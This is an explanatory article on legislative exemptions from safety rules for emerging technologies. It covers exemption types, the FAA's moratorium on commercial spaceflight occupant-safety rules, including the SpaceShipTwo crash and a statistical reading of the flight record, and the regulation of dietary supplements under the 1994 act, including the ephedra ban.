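# Legislative Exemptions from Safety Rules for Emerging Technologies and Their Track Record

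## What a safety exemption is and the forms it takes

A safety exemption is a provision of law that frees a product, an activity or a firm from a safety rule that would otherwise apply to it. Legislatures grant them to new technologies fairly often. Supporters usually argue that existing rules suit older products, or that writing rules now would stifle a new industry, while opponents reply that people get hurt in the meantime. The practice in the United States dates back to at least 1968, when Congress added a provision for temporary exemptions to its 1966 motor vehicle safety law, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The track record of such exemptions matters again because of proposals in 2025 and 2026 to limit the regulation of artificial intelligence.

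### How a product ordinarily meets safety law

Most products in the United States are subject to several layers of safety law. Congress passes a statute that covers a class of products and usually leaves the details to an agency. The agency writes rules, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Depending on the statute, the agency either checks a product before it can be sold or waits until afterwards.

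The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires approval before sale for some products but not for others. A company must prove that a new drug or complex medical device is safe and effective before selling it, a requirement known as premarket approval. X-ray machines and microwave ovens need only meet performance standards, and cosmetics can generally be sold without prior approval. The agency attributes these differences to the laws it enforces and the relative risks of the products. Premarket approval also determines who has the burden of proof. A drug's maker must show that it is safe, whereas the regulator must show that a face cream is unsafe.

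The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues safety standards for cars but does not approve them. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency periodically tests the vehicles they sell. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees everyday goods, has less power. According to *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, the commission must in most instances defer to voluntary standards that industry mostly writes, and it can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing.

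Outside the federal agencies, states have a general power to protect health and safety and can pass their own rules. People injured by a product can also sue under tort law, which requires those who wrongfully harm others to compensate them. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) notes that in many states a company's compliance with government rules counts as evidence in its favor, and that some courts treat it as conclusive proof that the product was not defective. It also cites the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, who defends lawsuits because no agency can foresee everything a firm might do, and juries can deal with what the rules missed.

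### The legal vocabulary

One small exemption covers replica vehicles, such as a new car that looks like a 1930s roadster. The Secretary of Transportation must exempt up to 325 of them a year from federal car safety standards for each low-volume manufacturer. The manufacturer must register, attach a permanent label to each car and submit an annual report. If the department does not rule on a complete registration within 90 days, the registration is automatically approved.

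A moratorium is a ban, usually for a set period, on making or enforcing rules of a certain kind. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot issue most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft until January 1, 2028. A sunset is a date on which a provision lapses unless the legislature renews it. The 1998 ban on new state taxes on internet access originally had a sunset of October 1, 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

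A waiver is an agency's case-by-case permission to depart from a standard. The Secretary of Transportation can waive even the license requirement for a rocket launch if, among other conditions, nobody is aboard and the waiver does not endanger the public. Immunity is a statutory bar on certain lawsuits against certain defendants. The best-known American example is Section 230 (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), under which a website does not count as the publisher of what its users post.

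Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rests on the Supremacy Clause. It is express when Congress writes it into the statute. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that those words displaced a set of California slaughterhouse rules, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both. Preemption is implied when a court infers it from a statute's structure and purpose. This can happen when federal regulation fills a whole field, as with nuclear safety, when a firm cannot obey both laws, or when a state law gets in the way of a federal goal. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court reads "impossible" generously, so that complying with both laws can count as impossible even if the company could stop selling the product.

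Federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. According to ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on health law, the Clean Water Act sets a floor, and states have adopted tougher standards. The U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws* sets a ceiling for car safety. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one.

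A savings clause limits preemption by "clarifying that federal law is not preempting certain categories of state law" (Duke University, 2022). Under the car statute's savings clause, compliance with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. Such a clause does not always preserve those suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt the injury claims before it, but still held that federal law preempted them by implication. The wording of a preemption provision can also decide whether it blocks lawsuits. The Court generally reads a ban on state "requirements" to include common-law duties, and so to block lawsuits, but in a 2002 boating case it read "a law or regulation" to mean only enacted rules, so the lawsuit could proceed.

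### Six forms of exemption

Six forms cover most of what Congress has done for emerging technologies.

| Form | Who loses power | Who keeps it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on rulemaking | The federal agency, on the paused subject, until a set date | The same agency on other subjects, such as the safety of bystanders | Commercial human spaceflight |
| Sale without prior approval | The agency, before sale | The agency after sale, if it can carry the burden of proof | Dietary supplements |
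| Exclusion by definition | The agency, over whatever falls outside the definition | States, courts and any agency with a separate statute | Fracking, hobby drones, some medical software |
| Capped waiver | No one outright; a standard stops binding a limited number of units | The agency, which grants and renews each waiver and sets its terms | Autonomous vehicles |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Courts and injured people, for the claims within the bar | Federal prosecutors, and plaintiffs whose claims fall outside the bar | Online platforms |
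| Block on state rules | States and localities | Congress and federal agencies | Internet taxes, derivatives, mortgages |

The power a regulator keeps under an exemption is often weaker than it appears. The FDA can act against a dangerous supplement, but under the U.S. Code the government must prove every element of its case, and the court decides each issue without deferring to the agency.

An exclusion by definition can depend on a single phrase. Federal drinking-water law regulates "underground injection" but defines the term to exclude fluids pumped underground for fracking, other than diesel fuels. Some exclusions only move a product from one regulator to another. Since 2002, low-speed electric bicycles have not counted as motor vehicles under federal car safety standards, and they are defined in the Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers everyday goods.

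The effect of a block on state rules depends almost entirely on whether a federal rule exists. In car safety, the ceiling binds a state only while a federal standard is in effect, so where there is none, a state may write its own. Congress can also block state rules without supplying a federal one, as it did with taxes on internet access, which leaves the subject with no rules at either level.

Many exemptions replace the missing rule with another requirement, usually disclosure. The operator of a commercial spacecraft must tell each passenger in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. A car with a waiver carries a permanent label naming the standards it is exempt from. Disclosure helps buyers who read it but does not protect others, such as drivers in nearby cars.

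### Exemption, restraint and the absence of a rule

An agency's decision not to act can look like an exemption. A December 2020 notice, which revived an older position, confirmed that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if its design makes the government's own test procedures unworkable (NHTSA, 2020). The notice gave makers of unusual vehicles some latitude, but Congress did not vote on it, and the agency can reverse it. The FAA has no such choice about spacecraft passengers, because it cannot write general rules for their safety until 2028.

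No rule has been written for some products. NHTSA has no standard for aftermarket seat covers, so their makers have nothing to certify. But seat covers count as motor vehicle equipment, so their makers must keep them free of safety defects. Buyers can still sue. Federal law limits state rules only where a federal standard exists, so a state could presumably write its own seat cover rule.

In political argument, "Congress exempted it" often means that Congress never addressed it. An agency with general authority can fill that kind of gap by issuing a rule, but undoing a statutory exemption takes another act of Congress.

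### The arguments for and against

Supporters of exemptions worry that rules written too early can keep better designs off the market. A standard for a young technology has to be based on the designs that exist, and it may stay in force after they are outdated. Agencies revise their rules slowly, so an early mistake can last a long time. Congress accepted a version of this argument when it let car manufacturers qualify for a waiver by showing that a standard would keep them from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as ordinary ones.

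They also argue that a young industry cannot bear the cost of compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, the moratorium on spaceflight rules was meant to let a new industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens. How well this argument fits an exemption depends on who gets the relief. A car maker that pleads economic hardship can get a waiver only if it built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year of production, tried in good faith to comply, and submits a complete financial statement. The spaceflight moratorium has no test of size or need, so a very rich company gets the same relief as a struggling one.

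Another argument for blocking state rules is uniformity. A firm that sells nationwide would otherwise face overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules, and federal experts may know more than a state legislature or a jury. Opponents answer, in the debate that Adkins and colleagues summarize, that states are where the country tries out policies and where citizens have the most say. The law professor Roderick Hills adds that state regulation makes Congress a more honest regulator. Lock-in is also an argument against federal ceilings, since a single national rule can lock in a bad choice just as an early rule can.

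Critics mainly fear that people will be harmed before there is evidence of a hazard. An exemption often removes the tests that would have found the hazard, so it may be discovered only after someone is injured. Under the spaceflight moratorium, for example, the FAA can restrict a design feature only after that feature has caused a serious or fatal injury in flight, or contributed to an event that carried a high risk of one.

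Critics also expect temporary relief to become permanent, and point to cases like the internet tax ban. Congress extended the original three-year ban eight times and made it permanent in 2016. Renewal alone does not prove that anything went wrong, since lawmakers may review a provision and decide to keep it. But at least four of those extensions were part of spending bills and another lasted only eleven days, which suggests little review. Firms that benefit from an exemption know it and have a strong reason to lobby for renewal, while most of the people the rule would have protected do not know they are affected.

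### What counts as a track record

Harm has to be measured per unit of use, such as per flight, mile or dose. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that, as of May 2025, no commercial mission had killed a passenger, a government astronaut or a member of the public, though a 2014 test flight killed one crew member. How reassuring that is depends on the number of flights. If every flight carries the same independent risk *p* of a death, the chance of *n* flights in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. A hundred flights without a death are therefore still compatible with a risk of nearly 3 in 100 per flight, and ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level takes about 3,000 such flights.

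Exemptions are also meant to promote growth, so the record has to include how fast the industry grew and whether new firms entered it. An exemption can wrongly get credit for growth that was already under way. When Congress enacted Section 230 in 1996, it stated in the law's findings that the internet had already "flourished" with a minimum of government regulation. The immunity cannot have caused that earlier growth, although supporters can fairly answer that the light regulation did.

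Exemptions also differ in how long it takes to correct a mistake. Even strict regimes make mistakes, and the damage depends on how long they last. A car waiver lapses after two or three years unless the manufacturer reapplies, which limits how long a bad one lasts. Only Congress can narrow a statutory immunity, and it did not exclude certain sex-trafficking claims from Section 230 until 2018.

These measures mean little without a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the exemption. Accidents or growth that follow an exemption may have other causes, and without the exemption the agency might have written a poor rule or none. Estimates often include a guess about the counterfactual that readers miss. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimated that the internet tax ban could cost states and localities as much as $6.5 billion a year. The Congressional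 Research Service points out that the center reached that figure by assuming every one of them would have applied its sales tax to internet access. Comparing places or products that an exemption covered with similar ones that it didn't gives better evidence. Such comparisons are scarce, largely because Congress tends to exempt a whole industry nationwide at once.

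## A pause on federal rulemaking: commercial human spaceflight

In June 2004 SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane from the California company Scaled Composites, carried a pilot into space and back. Until then, only governments had sent people into space. Six months later Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft and, in the same section of the law, postponed most of that authority for eight years. The FAA and the companies call this moratorium the "learning period." Congress has extended it eight times, and it now runs until January 1, 2028.

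### What Congress paused

During the moratorium, the FAA can issue a rule to protect the people on board only after an injury or near miss. The *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* also requires the rule to describe the incident and limits it to flights that carry someone for pay. Until the moratorium ends, the FAA cannot, for example, require an escape system on every passenger spacecraft simply because its engineers think one prudent.

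Congress left intact the FAA's power to protect everyone else. A company still needs a license to launch or reenter, and the FAA can attach any condition it considers necessary for public safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 50 mishaps in 433 commercial launches from 2000 to mid-January 2023, most of them without people aboard. None killed or seriously injured a member of the public. The FAA is still revising these rules. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that the agency proposed changes on flight aborts and reentry risks in November 2026, ahead of a wider licensing overhaul in 2027.

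Some of the public-safety rules protect passengers too. The FAA treats the crew as part of the system that protects people on the ground, since a pilot who passes out can lose control of the vehicle. It therefore sets crew qualifications and training and requires life support, smoke detection and fire suppression, according to its *Human Space Flight*. An operator must also show in a test flight that its vehicle works as intended before it carries passengers. Companies have disputed how far this reasoning extends. When the FAA wrote training rules for government astronauts in the *US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (2024), SpaceX argued that NASA's training requirements should suffice. The FAA replied that NASA has no authority over public safety during launch and reentry.

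The 2004 act also lets the FAA suspend a license after a serious injury if more flights would probably cause another. The suspension must be as short as possible. This power does not apply to experimental permits, which developers use for test flights.

### Consent and waivers of claims

Congress chose disclosure in place of most safety rules for passengers. The operator must give passengers the written warning that the government has not certified the vehicle, describe the known hazards, acknowledge that there may be unknown ones, and provide the safety record of its own vehicle and of all others that have carried people. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions before they sign, and the FAA checks before launch that the operator has met these requirements.

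The FAA compiles the general record that operators pass on to passengers. Its *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) lists 1,360 people on 419 flights as of December 20, 2025, of whom 20 died or were seriously injured. The totals combine the X-15 rocket planes of the 1960s and the Space Shuttle with the capsules now in use, so they give a passenger little idea of the risk on a particular vehicle.

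Supporters of informed consent can point out that the passengers are adults who choose an expensive adventure, and that the FAA's other rules protect bystanders. But an operator can disclose only the hazards it has found, and passengers have no practical way to check the engineering for flaws the operator missed.

Passengers also give up most of their right to sue, which might otherwise make up for the lack of a full set of safety rules. They do this through a waiver of claims, which, unlike an agency waiver, is a promise by each party to bear its own losses. The 2004 act required passengers to exchange such promises with the government. In 2015 Congress added passengers to the waivers that each operator must exchange with its customers and contractors, and the FAA has applied that change ever since. Under the U.S. Code, an operator must insure against claims by outsiders, a category that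 excludes passengers, for up to $500 million, or less if the FAA estimates a smaller probable loss. The passenger provision in the operator's waiver lapses on September 30, 2028, nine months after the moratorium.

### The SpaceShipTwo crash

The only accident that has met the test for an occupant-safety rule happened on October 31, 2014, over the Mojave Desert. SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites built for the space tourism company Virgin Galactic as the successor to SpaceShipOne, broke up during its fourth rocket-powered test flight. The copilot died, and the pilot parachuted down with serious injuries.

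The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the breakup to the "feather," a tail section that pivots upward to slow the vehicle during descent. Pilots were supposed to unlock the feather at about 1.4 times the speed of sound. The copilot unlocked it at about 0.8 times the speed of sound, when the forces on the tail were still strong enough to push it up without further command. The vehicle tore apart within seconds.

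The NTSB traced the probable cause back to the design. Scaled Composites had not considered that a single human error could destroy the vehicle, so it had not protected against one. Its hazard analysis assumed that trained pilots would operate the feather correctly every time.

An FAA rule already required companies seeking an experimental permit to analyze hazards from software and human error, as part of protecting the public. According to the NTSB, the FAA renewed Scaled Composites' permit without noticing that the company's analysis fell short. In 2013 the FAA noticed the shortfall and waived the requirement, though Scaled Composites had not asked for a waiver. The FAA justified the waiver by citing safeguards at the company, such as pilot training, but did not check that they were in place or would prevent a catastrophic error.

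The moratorium therefore did not remove the rule that might have caught the flaw, but it may still have contributed to the accident. The NTSB found that the line between questions about public safety and questions about the success of a flight was often unclear, and that FAA managers had cut some of their technical staff's questions to the company to reduce the burden on it. Pressure to decide on permits within the 120 days Congress allowed added to the problem. An agency with general authority over the safety of the people on board would have had less reason to hold those questions back. The FAA also has a legal duty to promote the industry it regulates. Congress removed the agency's similar duty toward airlines in 1996, after a high-profile crash.

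The FAA issued no occupant-safety rule afterwards, and the NTSB did not recommend one, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The NTSB instead asked for better guidance on human error and closer FAA review of permits. Virgin Galactic added a device to stop pilots from unlocking the feather too early. Supporters of the moratorium can fairly cite this as an example of a company fixing its own design without a rule. But the fix covered one feature of one vehicle, and no other company had to check its own vehicles for similar flaws.

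### How eight years became twenty-three

The original moratorium would have ended on December 23, 2012. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* list each change since.

| Signed | New end date | Type of law |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | October 1, 2015 | FAA reauthorization |
| September 2015 | April 1, 2016 | Short-term aviation extension |
| November 2015 | October 1, 2023 | Commercial space law |
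| September 2023 | January 1, 2024 | Short-term spending law |
| December 2023 | March 9, 2024 | Short-term aviation extension |
| March 2024 | May 11, 2024 | Short-term aviation extension |
| May 2024 | January 1, 2025 | FAA reauthorization |
| December 2024 | January 1, 2028 | Annual defense bill |

Only the November 2015 law was mainly about commercial space. Congress included the others in larger bills that it had strong reasons to pass. The May 2024 extension became law five days after the previous end date, so the FAA was technically free to propose general rules briefly, but it proposed none.

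The November 2015 law came closest to a plan for ending the moratorium. Congress ordered regular reports on the industry's voluntary safety standards, a list of measures for judging when the industry was ready for regulation, two transition plans and an independent review. The FAA delivered much of this late. The transition plan due in March 2018 arrived in February 2019, and the update due in March 2022 arrived in September 2023, days before the moratorium was to expire.

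The FAA hired the RAND Corporation, a research organization, for the independent review. In 2023 RAND recommended that Congress let the moratorium expire and give the FAA enough money to do the work. It did not find that the moratorium had helped the industry develop standards or prepare for regulation. It also found no measurable evidence that rules would force companies to reveal trade secrets, a common worry among them. In its own report that September, the FAA said that both it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework.

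All the commercial operators on the FAA's standing advisory committee called the moratorium crucial, and a senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before safer ones emerged. In its statement on the bill, the National Space Society, an advocacy group, supported the May 2024 extension as a limit on "premature and uninformed regulation." In April 2025, a separate committee of industry representatives and experts that the FAA convened to advise on occupant safety reported that it saw no urgent need for a new framework while the industry was still at an early stage.

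The FAA would gain authority and the companies would gain obligations, so each side had an interest in its answer. RAND had less at stake, which gives its recommendation more weight, although it based that recommendation on a small industry with little data.

They also had no agreed measure of readiness. In 2017 the FAA published a set of indicators, such as how many companies offer flights, whether insurers will cover them and how much safety data companies share. It set no thresholds, and RAND concluded that the indicators did not allow a scientifically valid assessment. The FAA's advisory committee said that regulation should wait until flights were routine and frequent, which could take decades. The committee of April 2025 recommended a new list of indicators. Without a threshold, Congress can justify another extension at almost any level of activity by calling the industry immature.

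### What the flight record can show

The FAA counts a catastrophic failure when someone on board dies or suffers a serious injury. By its count, commercial vehicles had carried people on 41 suborbital flights as of December 20, 2025, with one such failure, and on 19 orbital flights, with none. A suborbital flight reaches space and returns within minutes without circling the Earth. The Congressional Research Service used an earlier count of 36 suborbital flights, which gives a failure rate of 2.8 percent. The five later flights, all by Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket, lower the rate to 2.4 percent.

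With so few flights the rate is very uncertain. Assume again that every flight carries the same independent risk *p*. The lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the risk at which one or more failures in 41 flights would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴¹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.06 percent.

The upper end is the risk at which one failure or none would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

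(1 − *p*)⁴¹ + 41*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 12.9 percent.

For the earlier count of 36 flights, the same method gives an interval of about 0.07 to 14.5 percent. The table shows intervals calculated this way for individual vehicles and, for comparison, the government-run Space Shuttle.

| Vehicles | Flights with people | Catastrophic failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
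| All commercial suborbital | 41 | 1 | 2.4% | 0.06% to 12.9% |
| SpaceShipTwo | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% to 25% |
| New Shepard | 16 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 21% |
| All commercial orbital | 19 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 18% |
| Space Shuttle | 135 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.2% to 5.2% |

NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to the International Space Station to show that their design has no more than a 1 in 270 (0.37 percent) chance of killing the crew. Every interval in the table includes that figure, as well as risks many times higher. If suborbital flights had a risk of 1 in 270, there would be a 14 percent chance of at least one failure in 41 flights. If the risk were 1 in 10, there would be a 7 percent chance of at most one failure. The record therefore cannot show whether these flights meet NASA's standard or fall far short of it.

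In 2023 US airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights. Even the lower end of the suborbital interval is about 400 times that rate, so commercial spaceflight is far less safe than flying on an airliner. The comparison is based on a single crash, during a test flight of a new vehicle, and a mature vehicle may well be safer than the pooled figure suggests.

More flights will not soon show how safe commercial human spaceflight is. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk of failure is below 1 in 270 per flight would take about 810 flights in a row without a failure. US companies made 27 commercial flights with people aboard, suborbital and orbital, between January 2021 and June 2024. At that pace, 810 flights would take about a century.

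The count also leaves out near misses. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two NASA astronauts to the space station but developed thruster problems and helium leaks. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts stayed on the station for more than nine months (Smith 2026, *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028*). The FAA lists the flight as one without a catastrophic failure because nobody was hurt.

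### Did the moratorium help the industry grow?

Congress meant the moratorium to give a young industry room to develop, but growth was slow at first. US companies made 15 commercial flights with people aboard from 2004 through 2020, fewer than one a year. No paying passenger flew on an American commercial spacecraft during the moratorium's original eight-year term, and the first flew on New Shepard in July 2021. Growth came quickly after that, but 17 years is a long delay if the moratorium caused that growth. Supporters can answer that rockets take many years to build and that early rules might have scared off investors. Nobody can test that claim directly, because every American company worked under the same moratorium.

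NASA's role is a strong alternative explanation for the clean record of commercial orbital flight. SpaceX's Dragon capsule made 18 of the 19 commercial orbital flights in the FAA's count. SpaceX developed the crewed version under contract to NASA, which provided much of the money, promised regular business and set the 1 in 270 requirement. NASA, rather than the FAA, is responsible for crew safety on its own missions. Private customers have since flown on the same type of capsule. The clean record therefore comes mostly from a vehicle that had to meet a demanding contractual safety standard set by the government. It is weak evidence of how well companies do when no one sets such a standard.

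Starliner came out of the same NASA program, so government supervision did not guarantee a reliable vehicle. But NASA had the authority to keep its astronauts from riding home in it. No agency can make that decision to protect passengers on a private flight under the moratorium.

Suborbital tourism is a better test, since NASA did not set the safety standard for SpaceShipTwo or New Shepard passengers. Two companies entered that market and flew paying customers under the moratorium. Wealthy founders backed both, so it is hard to tell how much the absence of rules contributed.

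Congress also expected companies to use the time to write voluntary safety standards. The FAA reported in 2023 that these were less advanced than it had expected, and GAO described progress on human-safety standards as slow in 2024. The FAA's advisory committee had called the industry's use of published standards minimal. The FAA suggested that the lack of regulation was partly to blame, because a rule that sets a required level of performance gives companies a reason to agree on how to meet it. Another obstacle is that companies hesitate to share accident data that might help a rival. They also lack the legal protection airlines have when they voluntarily give safety data to the government.

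The April 2025 committee suggested instead that standards are developing at a pace that fits the industry's small size and how much it still has to learn. This is plausible, since three companies with very different vehicles have less to standardize than airlines do. But it weakens the argument that the moratorium gives the industry time to prepare for rules. If standards advance only as fast as the industry grows, more years without rules will not by themselves produce standards.

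### The decision due by 2028

Congress must act again before January 1, 2028 to keep the moratorium. Two bills in the previous Congress would have extended it, one to October 2031 and the other for five years from enactment, but neither became law. As of April 16, 2026, the law firm Akin Gump's *Space Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed no bill in the current Congress whose summary mentions the moratorium. The Congressional Research Service described the options in November 2026 without naming a pending bill. The apparent lack of a bill is weak evidence that Congress will let the moratorium lapse, because most past extensions came late and as part of other legislation.

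Passenger flights have become less frequent. Virgin Galactic retired SpaceShipTwo after a flight in June 2024 to concentrate on a successor. In January 2026, Blue Origin announced that it would pause New Shepard for at least two years to focus on lunar missions. Wikipedia's *2026 in spaceflight* lists only one crewed suborbital flight worldwide through June 23, with six people aboard. Private trips to orbit depend mainly on SpaceX. Supporters of an extension can argue that there is now less to regulate, while opponents can answer that now is a good time to write rules because few flights would have to adjust.

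Even if the moratorium ends on schedule and the FAA begins a rule in January 2028, the rule might not be final until about 2031. In 2023 the agency expected to need about five years from the start of its industry committee to a final rule, and the committee took two of those years. The FAA plans rules that set a level of safety and let each company choose how to meet it, which would reduce the risk of locking in current designs. Because flights are too few to measure safety directly, such a rule would probably have to rely on engineering estimates of risk, as NASA's 1 in 270 requirement does.

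Companies also doubt that the FAA can handle the work. GAO found that the FAA's space office regularly had fewer staff than authorized, and the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* records complaints about how long the FAA takes to review launch licenses. In 2025 the head of the office left, and the FAA closed the standing advisory committee Congress had told it to consult on voluntary standards. The occupant-safety committee also disbanded after its report, so the FAA has no formal channel for industry advice as the deadline approaches.

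## Sale without prior approval: dietary supplements

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company needs no approval to sell a dietary supplement, and the FDA must prove that a product breaks the law before forcing it off the market. Supplements include vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products that people take as pills, powders or liquids. The act has no expiration date. More than half of American adults take supplements, so this exemption has a much larger record than the moratorium on FAA safety rules for spacecraft passengers.

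### How the 1994 act works

The FDA had tried for decades to regulate supplements more strictly. In 1973 it decided to treat a vitamin or mineral product as a drug if a serving contained more than 150 percent of the recommended daily allowance. Congress barred such limits in 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Dietary Supplements* (2005). In the early 1990s the FDA tried treating supplement ingredients as food additives, which need approval unless experts generally recognize them as safe. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected that argument for capsules of black currant oil. The same year the FDA suggested that it might regulate some herbs as drugs and limit the strength of vitamins. Manufacturers and consumers protested, and Congress passed the act in October 1994, including a finding that the supplements then on sale were generally safe.

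The act places supplements in the same legal category as food and exempts their ingredients from the rules on food additives. A company need not send the FDA any evidence of safety for ingredients that were on the US market before October 15, 1994. At least 75 days before selling a newer ingredient, it must explain to the FDA why it expects the ingredient to be safe. If the FDA objects, the company may still sell the product, and the agency must take legal action to stop it. The company decides whether an ingredient is new, and a new mixture of old ingredients requires no notice.

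The main ground for removing a supplement is that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label recommends. Before the FDA refers such a case for a civil suit, it must give the company notice and a chance to respond. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also declare an imminent hazard, but must do so personally and then open a formal proceeding to confirm or withdraw the declaration.

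| Product | Step before sale | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement with old ingredients | None | The FDA: a significant or unreasonable risk |
| Supplement with a new ingredient | Notice 75 days ahead | The FDA: such a risk, or too little information to give reasonable assurance against one |
| Food additive | FDA approval | The maker: a reasonable certainty of no harm |
| New drug | FDA approval | The maker: safety and effectiveness |

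Both rules in this table once applied to stevia, a plant-based sweetener. Studies had found reduced sperm production and smaller litters in rodents that ate large amounts. The FDA considered the evidence too weak to show that stevia was safe, so it rejected petitions to approve it as a food additive. It also considered the evidence too weak to show an unreasonable risk, so it could not remove stevia supplements from the market. Its policy was therefore to seize foods with added stevia unless they carried a supplement label. The FDA has since accepted purified stevia extracts in food, so the stricter rule probably kept a useful product out of food for years.

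### Ephedra and the burden of proof

Ephedra is a shrub containing stimulants that raise blood pressure and heart rate. Companies sold it in the 1990s for weight loss, energy and athletic performance. The FDA issued its first safety alert about ephedra in 1994, according to *Dietary supplements*, a fact sheet from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a public policy nonprofit.

In June 1997, after reports of serious illnesses and some deaths among users, the FDA proposed limiting ephedra's stimulants to less than 8 milligrams per serving and less than 24 milligrams per day. It also proposed a label warning against use for more than seven days and a ban on combining ephedra with other stimulants. But such reports are weak evidence of cause, because some users of any popular product will have heart attacks anyway. In 1999 GAO agreed that the evidence justified concern but criticized the FDA for basing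 limits on dose and duration on these reports. In April 2000 the FDA withdrew the dose limits and the seven-day warning, but kept the ban on combinations and a general warning label as proposals.

The evidence was stronger by 2003, when RAND reviewed clinical trials and case reports on ephedra for the National Institutes of Health. It linked ephedra to heart palpitations, tremor, insomnia and psychiatric effects, and found limited evidence of short-term weight loss. It also identified 21 cases, including strokes, heart attacks and deaths, in which investigators had excluded other explanations with reasonable certainty.

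GAO examined the customer call records of Metabolife International, which sold an ephedra product. It found 14,684 records that mentioned at least one health problem, including 92 serious events. Most of the serious events with a recorded amount and duration of use happened to people who followed the label. The records cannot give a rate of harm without a count of users, but they weaken the idea that only misuse was dangerous. At the time, no law required companies to report such complaints to the FDA.

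The FDA banned ephedra supplements in February 2004, effective April 12. In its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), the agency interpreted "unreasonable risk" as a comparison of risks with benefits, and concluded that modest, short-term weight loss did not justify a risk of stroke, heart attack and death. It did not try to prove that ephedra had harmed particular people, and it did not decide whether the risk was also "significant."

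Nutraceutical, a supplement manufacturer, challenged the ban. In 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the act did not let the FDA weigh benefits, because food makers do not have to show any, and that the agency had not proved a risk at low doses. In *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach* (2006), an appeals court reversed the decision and upheld the ban at every dose.

The ephedra ban took effect about nine and a half years after Congress passed the act and six years and ten months after the FDA's first proposal. The lawsuit left the ban in doubt for more than two further years. The act explains part of the delay because it allowed ephedra to stay on sale despite gaps in the evidence that would have kept a new drug off the market.

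But in 1997 the FDA also chose to propose precise dose limits that its evidence could not support, when it could have weighed risks against benefits from the start. It faced organized opposition and received more than 41,000 form letters, most of them against further regulation. Without the act, the FDA would still have had to overcome the court's 1993 ruling on single-ingredient capsules, although it might have had more success against products that combined several ingredients.

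### How much harm supplements do

A team led by Andrew Geller of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2015 that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency room visits a year nationwide. The team extrapolated from cases at 63 hospitals between 2004 and 2013, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18,600 to 27,400. The true number is probably larger, because patients and doctors often fail to connect symptoms with a supplement. About a fifth of the visits involved children who had swallowed supplements without supervision, a hazard that safer packaging addresses better than premarket approval.

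Assuming about 120 million adult users, this is roughly one visit a year for every 5,000 users. That average risk is low, but it covers both multivitamins and weight-loss stimulants, so it doesn't show which products are dangerous.

The FDA learns of few of these injuries. In 2023 it received just over 2,000 reports of adverse events from supplements, about 4 percent of the more than 50,000 it estimates occur each year, according to figures from Senator Dick Durbin in the National Law Review's *Senator Reintroduces Dietary Supplement Legislation* (2026). The FDA relies partly on such reports to find products to investigate and to build cases against them.

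The Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, a research project at several US hospitals, studies patients whose livers were probably damaged by a medicine or supplement. Avigan, Mozersky and Seeff (2016), in *Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives in Herbal and Dietary Supplement Associated Hepatotoxicity*, report that 15.5 percent of its cases overall were due to supplements, and that this share rose from 7 percent to 20 percent between 2004 and 2013.

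These figures are shares of cases, not rates of injury among users. For every 100 drug cases there were about 7.5 supplement cases at the start and 25 at the end, so supplement injuries more than tripled if drug injuries held steady. The ratio could have risen this much without any increase in supplement injuries only if drug injuries fell by 70 percent, which seems unlikely. Greater supplement use explains little of the rise, since the share of adults who had taken a supplement in the past month rose only from 42 percent in 1988–1994 to 53 percent in 2003–2006. A shift toward riskier products could explain more, as could greater awareness among doctors, who may have become more likely to suspect supplements and refer patients to the network.

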